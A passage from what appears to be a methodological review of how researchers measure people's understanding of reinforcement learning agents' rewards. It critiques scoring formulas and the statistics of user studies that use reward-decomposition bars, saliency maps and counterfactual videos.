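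The meaning of a score also depends on the number of features. Three features have three pairwise rankings, but six have fifteen, so the full set grows from 6 items to 21. A person who learns exactly three features and their order scores 1 in the smaller task and 6/21, or 0.29, in the larger one. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) applied a suite of such assessments and found that people understood rewards with more features less well. This is plausible, but with the overlap formula, scores can fall this way even when people learn just as many facts.

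### Choosing and demonstrating behaviour

The other two assessments in Sanneman and Shah's suite are about behaviour. In *preference elicitation*, people see several trajectories and choose the one that is best by the agent's reward function. Their score is the share of correct choices:

share correct = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|,

where q_H is the set of the person's choices and q_R the set of correct ones. Nobody has to put anything into words, and the trade-offs are visible in what happens. The result depends heavily on the trajectories, though. Almost anyone can tell a crash from a safe landing, whereas two safe landings that differ slightly in fuel use would defeat most people. Sanneman and Shah planned to select the trajectories with a method that finds the most informative comparisons, originally meant for robots that learn from people's answers. Shares from two studies are comparable only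 if the choices were about equally hard.

In a *best demonstration*, people control the agent and show what they think it should do. The score is one minus the *normalised regret*, where regret is the reward that the person's trajectory failed to collect:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*).

R(ξ*) is the reward of the best possible trajectory, and R(ξ_H) is the reward of the person's trajectory. If the best trajectory earns 100 points and the person's earns 80, the score is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8.

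Adding 100 points to every trajectory, perhaps as a bonus for taking part, changes neither their order nor the 20-point gap. But it raises the score to 1 − 20/200 = 0.9, even though nobody has learned anything. In a task with only penalties, a flawed demonstration can score higher than a perfect one. If the best trajectory's reward is −10 and the person's is −20, the formula gives 2, while a perfect demonstration gets 1. Both problems arise because the formula simplifies to R(ξ_H)/R(ξ*), and a ratio of rewards makes sense only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero.

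Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, discuss ratios of this kind and note that they need inverting when rewards are negative, and normalising when rewards can be either positive or negative. One simple repair is to measure everything from a baseline R_0, such as the average reward of people who have seen no explanation:

score = (R(ξ_H) − R_0) / (R(ξ*) − R_0).

Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward no longer changes the score. The baseline can also make a good result look much weaker. If uninformed people get 70 of the 100 points, a demonstration that gets 80 points scores (80 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 0.33.

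How well people do on a demonstration also depends on their skill. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task that was one of the four test domains Sanneman and Shah proposed, a person could know the reward function perfectly and still crash. A study can reduce this problem by letting people draw a path or choose from a few manoeuvres instead of steering the spacecraft.

Good behaviour on one map may also be weak evidence of what a person believes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora studied the same measurement problem with the roles reversed, where robots learn a person's reward weights. In one of their examples, a robot planning a curved path should give equal weight to a short route and a smooth ride. One estimate weighted them 40–60 and the other 60–40, so the two were equally wrong. On the first map, the path planned with the 40–60 weights fell short of the best reward by 0.08, and the 60–40 path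 by 0.52. When the goal moved, the shortfalls were 0.17 and zero, respectively.

In the worst case, the loss of reward is provably unlimited, however close the weights are to the true ones. In simulations of three robot tasks, the correlation between having similar weights and collecting a high reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. So a person's knowledge of the weights and their ability to produce good behaviour need separate tests, and the test of behaviour needs more than one map.

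### How much guessing is worth

People who know nothing about the agent still get some answers right by guessing. If a question asks which of two components the agent values more, a guess is right half the time. Adding an "indifferent" option lowers this to one third. For the tank game, Anderson and colleagues used a guess rate of 25%, since there were four quarters to attack.

When researchers ask which of two things an agent prefers, they sometimes have to include "indifferent" as an answer. In a study by Septon and colleagues, one driving agent earned 15 points for being in the right-most lane and nothing for changing lanes or speeding up. It had no preference between the last two, so a person who understood it perfectly couldn't choose one.

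A standard correction puts scores with different guess rates on the same scale. If g is the guess rate, the corrected score is

(share correct − g) / (1 − g),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. With two options, 60% correct becomes 0.2. With three, it becomes 0.4. Luck matters for individuals as well. On ten questions with two options, a person who guesses every time has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, but with three options the chance is only 2%. A researcher who wants to identify which participants understood the agent, rather than compare group averages, therefore needs many questions or more options.

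These rates assume that people guess evenly among the options, and they often won't. Many people may avoid "indifferent" because it feels like giving up. If the agent does have a preference, someone who guesses but never picks "indifferent" will be right half the time, even though the question has three answers.

Common sense raises the guess rate further. On a tank map with two enemies and two friends, a person who knows only that the agent attacks enemies will be right about half the time. That person will always be right on a map with one enemy, as nearly everyone in the experiment was. The 25% figure applies only to clicking at random, which few people do. A control group that answers the same questions without an explanation gives a better baseline. It also works for free descriptions, where no guess rate can be calculated.

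Random guessing also gives an average overlap score above zero. If three of the six features on a list matter and a person ticks three at random, the overlap averages 0.37, ignoring rankings.

### Adding the scores together

Sanneman and Shah combine the two scores about features into one composite and the two about behaviour into another, then add the composites for an overall score. The four scores get equal weight because each is normalised, meaning that it is supposed to run from 0 to 1.

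A shared range isn't enough to justify combining the parts into one score. Guessing scores 0.5 on average when people choose between two trajectories, but close to 0 in a free description. Scores may also vary more on some parts than on others. If every demonstration scores between 0.90 and 0.98 while the descriptions range from 0.1 to 0.8, the overall ranking of participants will depend far more on the descriptions, even if the two are weighted equally.

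The total can also hide the most useful result. If one person scores 0.9 on both feature tests and 0.5 on both behaviour tests, and another does the reverse, both total 2.8. The first can say what the agent values but chooses between two trajectories no better than chance. The second recognises the agent's preferred behaviour but can't fully explain it. The owner of a faulty agent would want the first person's help with the reward function and the second's help spotting bad behaviour.

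Later evidence supports keeping the two composites apart. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four such metrics on people and ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The analysis found two components. *Feature alignment* is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting behaviour is. This fits the division in the 2021 proposal but gives no reason to treat a point of one as equal to a point of the other. A study that reports both scores can leave out their sum without losing information.

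### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A newer measure avoids some of these problems. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to help engineers check a reward function against the wishes of someone who knows the task, such as an experienced driver. The expert says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs. The reward function also ranks each pair, since one trajectory has the higher return. The coefficient measures how well the two sets of rankings agree:

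σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only according to the expert. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would not. Someone who prefers staying parked agrees with the reward function on five of the six pairs of options and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

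Because only the order of the returns matters, adding 100 points to every trajectory or doubling every reward has no effect. *Potential-based shaping*, one kind of shaping reward, also preserves the order if the trajectories being compared start in the same state, because over a long run it cancels out except for an amount that depends on that state.

In small studies, the coefficient has worked well for its original purpose. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple game about finding food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another eleven practitioners set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander themselves. Agents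 trained with those weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The same paper also turned the coefficient into a training objective, so that a program could learn a reward function from people's preferences.

Neither paper used it to score what people believe about an agent, but it could be adapted. According to the 2025 paper, the formula can compare any two reward functions, and a person's beliefs about the agent can take the place of one of them. A researcher would show pairs of clips, ask which one earns the agent more points, and compare the answers with the agent's actual returns. Suppose a person gets seven of ten pairs right and two wrong, and calls the last one a tie when it isn't. The coefficient is (7 − 2)/√(9 × 10), or 0.53.

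The coefficient would be a modest improvement on Sanneman and Shah's share of correct choices. Without ties, it equals twice the share correct minus one, which is exactly the share corrected for guessing between two options. With ties, the two measures differ, and the coefficient is flawed for this purpose because it leaves out pairs that both the person and the agent consider tied. A person who correctly sees that the agent is indifferent therefore gets no credit for it. A mistake about two nearly equal clips also lowers the coefficient as much as a mistake about a very good clip and a very bad one.

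Muslimani and colleagues recommend clips that show clearly different behaviour. In their food-and-water game, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. A person who ranks 12 clips compares 66 pairs, but those comparisons are not independent, so a statistical test should treat the person as the unit of analysis.

The wording of the question matters even more. The original method asks people which trajectory they prefer, but here they would have to set their own preferences aside. In the tank game, someone who hates to see friendly forts damaged might mark down every clip in which it happens, even though they know the agent would accept the loss.

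## A strategy-game experiment with reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson and colleagues ran the tank-game experiment at Oregon State University in September and October 2018, with 124 people who had no training in AI. They compared reward bars, saliency maps, both displays together, and no explanation. They published a short report in 2019 and a full article in 2020. The main finding is that people who saw both displays described the agent better than people who saw neither, but it is less clear how much the bars contributed to this difference.

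### The game and the four groups

Everyone watched the same trained agent make the same 14 decisions. Its possible targets included large and small forts, and the large ones had more health and did more damage in return. The tank died four times during the session, ending a round each time.

All participants saw the map, the attack and the change in score, so even the 31 people who got no explanation could learn by watching. Another 31 also saw saliency maps, 32 saw reward bars, and 30 saw both. These group sizes follow from the degrees of freedom in the published tests. The bars covered all six reward components for each of the four possible attacks, which put 24 bars on the screen.

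To make the saliency maps, the researchers altered one object at a time and recorded how much the agent's Q-value changed. For example, they turned a large fort into a small one, turned an enemy into a friend, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. The more the value changed, the brighter the object appeared. There were separate maps for health, size, side, tanks and the difference between forts and cities. The maps used the absolute size of the change, so a bright fort on the health map showed that the fort's health mattered, but not whether more health made it a better or worse target.

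Each two-hour session began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. The researchers described the saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall" and the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's attack and wrote their reason before they saw the explanation. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words and rated how demanding the task was.

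The groups also answered different questions during the experiment. People who saw reward bars had to say which bar was most important and why, people who saw saliency maps answered the same question about the maps, and people who saw both answered both. The group without explanations was not asked a similar question. Some of the benefit of a display may therefore come from having to stop and think about the agent, and a question about the game map alone might also have prompted people to do that.

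### Better descriptions with both displays

The researchers scored the final descriptions with the rubric that gives 25 points for each of four basic ideas. People who saw both displays scored higher than people who saw neither (F = 8.37, p = .005). If the displays had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about one in 200 such experiments.

Anderson and colleagues don't state the gap in points, but their variance table is enough to calculate it. The sum of squares between two groups equals n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared gap between their averages. With 31 and 30 people,

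7847 = 15.2 × gap², so the gap is about 23 points.

The remaining variance, 937.6, corresponds to a standard deviation of 31 points, so the effect size d is about 0.74. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 7 to 38 points. On average, people with both displays mentioned almost one more basic idea than people with neither, though the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

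The researchers then pooled the groups. The 62 people who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than the 62 who did not (p = .012). The 61 people who saw saliency maps scored somewhat higher than the 63 who did not, but the difference was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .086).

Most of the advantage of the bars may come from one idea, that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars. The idea appeared in the answers of 58% of people with bars and 16% of those without. It earned 25 points, so it accounts for about 10 points of the difference in average scores. The full difference, pooled across groups with and without bars, is about 14 points if scores varied as much across all four groups as they did in the two groups with a published variance.

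Participants had looked at predicted scores for two hours, so it's not surprising that they wrote about the score. Some clearly understood how the bars worked. One explained that the agent adds up the penalties and rewards of each action and takes the action with the greatest total. This correctly describes how the agent chooses, but it doesn't describe what the agent values most.

### Did the bars work on their own?

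Nearly half of the people in the pooled group also had saliency maps, so the pooled test can't separate the effect of the bars alone from their effect in combination with the maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that reward decomposition contributed to people's understanding.

Medical researchers know this problem from trials that give patients drug A, drug B, both or neither. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* that comparing everyone who got A with everyone who did not assumes that A has the same effect with B as without it. If the effects differ, the drugs *interact*, and the pooled difference is an average of the two.

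The table below shows how much this matters. The scores are invented, but every column reproduces the experiment's three estimated gaps: 23 points between both displays and neither, 14 for the pooled bars, and 9 for the pooled saliency maps.

| Group | The effects add up | Bars help only with maps | Bars alone are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Saliency maps | 49 | 35 | 58 |
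| Reward bars | 54 | 40 | 63 |
| Both | 63 | 63 | 63 |

Bars alone add 14 points over no explanation in the first column of scores, none in the second and 23 in the third. All three columns are equally consistent with the three published comparisons. When the groups are the same size, the two pooled gaps always add up to the gap between both displays and neither, so the third comparison adds no information about the averages.

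Comparing bars alone with no explanation would settle the matter. Anderson and colleagues plot the scores of all four groups but don't report this test, though they conclude that the combination of displays was needed to produce a significant improvement over no explanation. Even if bars alone fell short of significance, that would be poor evidence that they don't work. With 32 people in one group, 31 in the other, and the same spread of scores, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. If bars alone added 14 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more often than not.

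There is also good reason to expect an interaction. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers can make one less likely by choosing treatments that work in different ways or at different times, but here the two displays appeared on the same screen and people had to divide the same eight minutes between them. People with saliency maps alone also saw only one row of maps, for the action the agent took, while people with both displays could look at up to four rows and see which objects affected a particular bar. The extra points scored by the group with both displays could come from the bars, the extra maps, or being able to connect the two.

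Later evidence gives little support to saliency maps on their own. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who saw a saliency map named the agent's goal correctly 22.5% of the time, no better than guessing among the four options. For every goal, the most popular answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose its life, for example, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. This suggests that people make up their own explanations of why a bright object matters. The result doesn't carry over directly to the tank game, though, because participants saw single images rather than watching the agent make a series of decisions.

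### What people with bars noticed

The bars revealed a flaw in the agent. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had an enemy to attack, yet many of its bars for harm to friends were strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and traced it to random attacks on friends during training, which SARSA had included in its value estimates.

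Eight people described this unfounded fear, and all eight had seen the bars. This was expected, since the flaw was hardly visible anywhere else. The other 54 people who saw the bars didn't mention it, which may be more revealing. Some of them may have noticed the tall negative bars and taken them for a sensible concern.

Even the people who spotted the fear explained it by events in the game. One thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. The person who wrote the highest-scoring description worked out that by the third decision the agent was assigning a positive value to its own destruction. This person reasoned that a weakened tank could survive only by attacking its allies, so the agent preferred large, healthy forts that would do it the most damage. This was a careful reading of the bars, but nothing on the screen could have shown that the fear was left over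 from random moves in training. An owner who accepted the explanation might lower the penalty for hitting friends instead of changing the learning method, which caused the fear.

Anderson and colleagues report two other differences of this kind. Nine of the 13 people who wrote that the agent plans for future rewards had seen reward bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when about to die had seen saliency maps. Both differences are plausible, but about half of all participants saw each display, and splits at least this uneven would arise by chance roughly one time in four. The researchers also chose these ideas from a list of 18 because they looked interesting, which makes chance patterns more likely.

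### Predicting the next attack

The prediction results are much less favourable to explanations of any kind. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly.

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both displays had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and people with no explanation had the highest. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, which fits the reasons participants wrote at decision 6. One person with no explanation correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. A person with both displays considered the tank's own health, then friends and enemies, then the agent's preference for healthier targets, and chose the wrong quarter.

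But three last places out of fourteen is about what chance would produce, since each of the four groups would come last three or four times on average if the displays made no difference. The group without explanations came first on all three occasions, which is more suggestive, though the researchers picked out this pattern after seeing the results.

People who saw only reward bars did worst at decision 10, which all 32 of them got wrong. If they had clicked on quarters at random, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 10,000, so they must have shared some mistaken expectation. The agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. One person with bars explained a wrong answer by pointing to the large fort with the least health. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent considered its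 own health. A few people with both displays did take the agent's health into account and were right, but no group, including those with saliency maps, did better than 25% at this decision.

The bars seemed to help most when enemy tanks were on the map. The agent ignored an enemy tank unless it was the only enemy available, even when the tank was threatening a friendly city, but most people expected it to protect the city. At all three decisions with enemy tanks (3, 4 and 7), both groups with bars predicted the attack more accurately than both groups without them. People with bars tended to explain that destroying a fort was worth more than destroying a tank. None of the six reward components was named after tanks, which may have made the agent's indifference to them easier to guess.

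The size of this advantage is uncertain. At decision 4, only 19 people were right, and 68% of them had seen bars. That comes to about 13 of the 62 people with bars and 6 of the 62 without, a difference that could easily be luck. Even the better figure, 21%, is below the 25% that random clicking would achieve. (The published numbers for this decision don't agree with each other. The article also gives the share of wrong predictions as 77%, but 19 correct answers out of 124 would make it 85%.)

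The researchers report no overall test of accuracy because, they argue, effects at different decisions would cancel out. This is a fair reason to examine each decision separately. But if the effects cancel out, the bars did not improve prediction overall, at least for these 14 decisions. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest that researchers can also ask which action an agent rates worst. That question would have suited the tank experiment and might have shown more, since the bars covered all four attacks but participants had to predict only the one the agent would choose.

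### Imagining the next chart

Anderson and colleagues also coded the reasons people gave for their predictions, and found that the bars changed how people approached the task. Many people who saw the bars imagined the next chart and picked the attack they thought would have the tallest bars. One wrote that an object would bring "the most damage rewards" and the most rewards for destruction. The table shows how often, on average, people gave two kinds of reason over the 14 decisions.

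| Group | Features of the current map | The explanation they expected to see |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 11.6 | Not applicable |
| Saliency maps | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward bars | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Both | 10.4 | 3.3 |

The groups differed significantly on both kinds of reason (p = .0007 for the map and p = .00005 for the expected explanation). People who saw only bars relied on the map less than the others did. When people with both displays imagined an explanation, they imagined only the bars 91% of the time.

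Encouragingly, the participants, who had no AI training, adopted the idea that the agent compares expected rewards and tried to do the same. But their predictions didn't become more accurate overall. To imagine the right chart, a person has to estimate six quantities for each of four attacks from the map. Someone who focuses on the chart and neglects the map misses the information that determines the bars.

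The layout may have contributed, since the bars were some distance from the map and people with limited time may have spent too much of it on the bars. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so this is a guess. Their coding may also exaggerate the contrast with saliency maps. If a person with saliency maps mentioned a small fort with low health, the coders counted this as a feature of the map, although the person might have been picturing the next size and health maps.

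### Effort and time

After the task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that measures things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who saw bars, alone or with saliency maps, reported higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). The averages were about half a standard deviation apart (g = 0.54). Septon and colleagues later expected bars to be easier to interpret than saliency maps, because bars are more explicit about the agent's reasons. These ratings don't refute that, since a chart can be tiring to read and still lead to correct conclusions, but they show that explicit information can take more work.

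People with both displays also ran out of time more often. They had 17 timeouts, about 4% of their decisions, while the other three groups combined had 10, less than 1% of theirs. Anderson and colleagues found that, at every decision, people with both displays took longer than the sum of the time people needed with no explanation, the extra time for bars and the extra time for saliency maps. The additional rows of saliency maps are one likely reason.

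The 2020 article makes a similar claim about how rushed people felt. It predicts the rating for both displays as

saliency maps + bars − no explanation,

using the average rating of each group, and finds that people with both displays felt more time pressure than this (p = .015). The test treats the predicted value as exact, although it depends on the averages of three other groups of about 30 people. If ratings varied equally in all four groups, allowing for that uncertainty would cut the test statistic from 2.29 to about 1.2, well short of significance. The recorded times and timeouts are better evidence that the combination was a burden.

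### Sessions, backgrounds and the number of tests

The researchers assigned displays to whole sessions, not to individuals. There were 55 sessions with one to six people in each, and everyone in a session saw the same display. People in the same room may resemble each other, for example because friends signed up together, and then they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

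design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average number of people in a group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. The guide puts typical values of the ICC between 0.01 and 0.10 for teaching delivered at the level of a site or programme. Here m is about 2.25, so even an ICC of 0.10 gives a design effect of only 1.13. That would move the p-value for both displays against neither from .005 to about .008, and the one for the pooled bars from .012 to about .018. Assignment by session is a small problem in this experiment.

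The groups also differed in background. By the published percentages, 39 of the 62 people with bars were engineering majors, compared with 24 of the 62 without. This imbalance would explain about one point of the difference in description scores, because the correlation between studying engineering and the score was only 0.08 across all participants.

People who had played strategy games for at least ten hours tended to write better descriptions if they had no explanation (a correlation of 0.44) or only saliency maps (0.31). The correlation was close to zero with only the reward bars and slightly negative with both displays. Perhaps the bars gave beginners information that experienced players could work out for themselves. However, only five people in the group without explanations and four in the group with both displays lacked this experience, so a few answers could have produced the whole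 pattern.

A more serious concern is that the 2020 article reports eight tests of differences between groups without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by eight, which gives about .006. The advantage of seeing both displays over seeing neither still meets this threshold, as do the differences in the reasons people gave for their predictions. The pooled advantage of the bars doesn't meet it, and the difference in mental demand narrowly misses it.

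All of this evidence comes from one agent, whose training distorted its bars, and from one chart design with 24 bars. A chart comparing only the two best attacks would have had 12. Anderson and colleagues kept the game small so that everyone would consider the same few options, and they warn that their results may not hold for agents with many more options. StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, offers around 10²⁶ possible actions at a time, so a designer would have to choose a handful to show.

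## Tests in which people rank an agent's priorities

In the tank experiment, people described a single agent, and an answer could score well without mentioning how the agent weighed one kind of reward against another. Ranking tests measure this directly. Researchers train several agents in the same game with different reward functions, show people an explanation of each agent's decisions, and ask which of two reward components that agent prioritizes. Because the agents' priorities differ, a general hunch about how to play the game will be right for only some of them.

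### Four drivers and three Pacmans

For *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues ran two experiments in which people ranked an agent's priorities, one with a driving game and one with Pacman. The driving agents earned points as they drove and lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the episode.

| Driving agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-most lane |
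|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

One Pacman agent preferred normal pills, another preferred power pills, and the third preferred blue ghosts. For each pair of components, people chose the one the agent cared about more or said it cared about both equally. Their score was the share of correct answers.

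The researchers recruited 164 people for each game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded people who failed an attention question or finished suspiciously fast, which left 127 in the driving game (a 23% loss) and 159 in Pacman (a 3% loss). The speed cut-off depended partly on each group's average time, so the exclusions could have made the driving groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

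Each experiment had four groups. Half the participants saw reward bars, and within each half some saw highlighted states and others saw typical ones.

### Choosing which moments to show

Each bar chart explains one decision, so researchers have to choose which decisions to explain. To get typical states, Septon and colleagues sampled at random from recordings of the agent's play, which favours situations the agent meets often. They drew ten samples for each driving agent and five for each Pacman agent, so that the result would not depend on a single sample.

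For highlighted states they used HIGHLIGHTS, a method of building policy summaries that looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the usual definition of a state's importance:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

As the agent plays, the program keeps a short list of the most important states so far. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if it is more important. In a variant for more diverse summaries, a new state can replace only the state on the list that is most similar to it.

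Suppose the tank can attack quarter A for 70, quarter B for 60 or a friendly town for −100. The state's importance is the gap between the best and worst actions, 170, which is high because attacking the town is so bad. Septon and colleagues used this rule for driving. For Pacman they used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 10 in the tank example. Pacman has redundant diagonal moves whose Q-values are always low, so the worst action's value is little help in judging a state's importance.

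Neither rule selects states for conflicts between reward components. A driving state may have a large gap because one action leads to a crash, and avoiding the crash doesn't show whether the agent prefers speed or lane changes. This may be why highlighting did not help in the driving game. Septon and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the game allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of states to matter.

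### Better rankings with bars

Bars raised accuracy in both games. In the driving game, both groups with bars did better than both groups without them, with p-values between .014 and .018. In Pacman, all four comparisons had p-values below .001. The driving result is weaker evidence, because most of the tests were one-sided and none of its p-values would stay significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons between the groups.

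Highlighted states helped only in Pacman, and only for people who weren't shown bars (p = .002). Adding highlighted states to bars produced no significant overall gain in either game.

Septon and colleagues argue that highlighting helped people who were shown bars when an agent's preferences were close. They give one example from each game, shown here as the share of correct answers.

| What people saw | Speeding up (8 points) or changing lanes (5 points) | Blue ghosts or normal pills, for the Blue Ghost agent |
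|---|---|---|
| Bars, highlighted states | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Bars, typical states | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| No bars, highlighted states | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| No bars, typical states | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In the driving example, people who saw bars scored 0.11 higher with highlighting. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked these examples from seven agents after seeing the results.

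The Pacman example shows that bars help people little when two of them are nearly the same height. The Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pills were almost the same. Every group scored below 0.33, the score expected from guessing among three answers. Among people who saw highlighted states, those who also saw bars did no better than those who didn't.

### Videos of the action the agent rejected

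Reward bars show what an agent expects from an action but not what happens on the road afterward. Amitai and colleagues made videos of the consequences. Their program stops a recorded drive, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and lets it drive as usual for a few more steps. The video shows both drives together, with the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it.

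In study 1, 115 people judged the first three driving agents in the table above. Each person saw four moments per agent in one type of display: plain summary videos (27 people), counterfactual videos (30), bars (31), or counterfactual videos with bars (27). In study 2, each of 49 people saw a different type of display for each agent, and none saw the plain summaries. The last two columns of the next table give scores corrected for guessing among three answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

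| Display | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 1, corrected | Study 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary videos | 0.31 | – | −0.04 | – |
| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In both studies, people did better with the combined display than with bars alone or counterfactual videos alone (p < .001 for each comparison), and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. The advantage was large. In study 1, pairing each person who saw only bars with each person who saw the combined display gives 31 × 27 = 837 pairs. The published test statistic implies that the person with the combined display did better in about 76% of them, counting ties as half.

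Study 2 always showed the combined display last, so practice may have raised its score. Study 1 doesn't have this problem, and its result was almost the same.

Amitai and colleagues call the displays complementary, which could mean only that each adds something or that they work especially well together. The averages for all four groups, which were missing from the reports on the tank experiment, allow a rough check of the second possibility. Compared with plain summaries, bars raised the average score by 0.14 and counterfactual videos raised it by 0.11. If the two gains simply added up, the combined display would score 0.56. It scored 0.64, but with about 30 people in each group, the 0.08 difference could be due to chance.

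### Is 0.45 better than guessing?

Amitai and colleagues write that bars and counterfactual videos each led people to perform better than chance. Their sample question is whether the agent cares more about high speed or changing lanes. If those were the only two answers, guessing would score 0.5, and the bars group, which scored lower, would have done worse than chance.

An earlier paper, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), appears to describe the same two studies and mentions that people could also answer that the agent was indifferent. With three possible answers, random guessing scores 0.33.

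Guessing yields a higher score if people avoid "indifferent", which was never correct because all three agents had strict preferences. Someone who guessed and chose "indifferent" only 10% of the time would score 0.45, the same as people with bars.

The plain-summary group is a better baseline, and the bars group scored 0.14 higher, so bars alone probably helped. The article reports a test against this baseline only for the combined display. But with groups of 31 and 27, a gap of 0.14 would be significant if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 0.27. That is likely, since guessing on nine questions with three answers each gives a standard deviation of 0.16.

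In the earlier account, study 1 has only 90 participants and no plain-summary group. If the researchers recruited that group later, they didn't randomly assign people to it along with the others, so the baseline is less trustworthy.

### What else differed between the groups

In the experiments by Septon and colleagues, people without bars watched videos, while people with bars saw still images. The researchers chose stills because an earlier study with saliency maps suggested that details are hard to follow in video. The clips showed ten game states before and after the chosen moment, so people without bars saw much more of the agent's behaviour. That should have helped them, which makes the bars' advantage more impressive. But the clips may have misled people. In the close driving case, both video groups scored below 0.33. Testing people with still images without bars would show how much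 of the difference was due to the bars.

The same problem affects the result for highlighted states. One participant worked out the Power Pill agent's preference by noticing that Pacman would "go for a power pill, eat it and turn around", which a still image can't show. Highlighting may have added nothing for people who were shown bars because the stills left out the part of the clip that made the moment informative.

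In the later experiments, people with bars alone saw them only for the action the agent chose, while the combined display added both the video and bars for the action it rejected. Those extra bars could matter a great deal. In the tank example, the bars for attack A show that the agent expects to destroy a fort, but people need the bars for attack B to see what it gave up to do so. The rise from 0.45 to 0.64 could have come from the video, the extra bars, or both together.

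Amitai and colleagues point out that extra information doesn't always help, citing the overload in the tank experiment. That makes the improvement more interesting but doesn't identify its cause, which would require a group that saw bars for both actions and no video. The earlier driving experiment can't identify the cause either. Its charts covered all five actions, but it had no group that saw bars for the chosen action alone.

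The choice of states also matters. Amitai and colleagues could not use the HIGHLIGHTS rule, because after one forced action the agents usually steered straight back to their original path and the two futures looked nearly identical. They measured importance by how differently the futures ended:

Im(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_rejected)|,

where V is the expected return from a state, and the two states are those the agent reaches a few steps after taking the chosen or the rejected action.

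The researchers then reran the main study with typical states. When those states were informative, all the displays helped, with no significant difference between them. When the states were less informative, only the combined display did better than what the article calls a coin toss. The large advantage in the main study may therefore depend on which states people see. Anyone repeating the comparison should decide what counts as an informative state before collecting answers.

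Other experiments also suggest that showing people badly chosen moments can mislead them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people picked an agent's behaviour from three options. They were right 36.38% of the time when they saw the agent continue from counterfactual states, barely above chance. They did worse when they saw randomly chosen states or "critical" states, which seemed to mislead them. None of the clips from those two methods showed the agent in the room where it would start the test. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared ways of showing people how an agent had changed after further training. Side-by-side clips chosen for a salient contrast helped people judge more accurately and generalise about the agent's behaviour.

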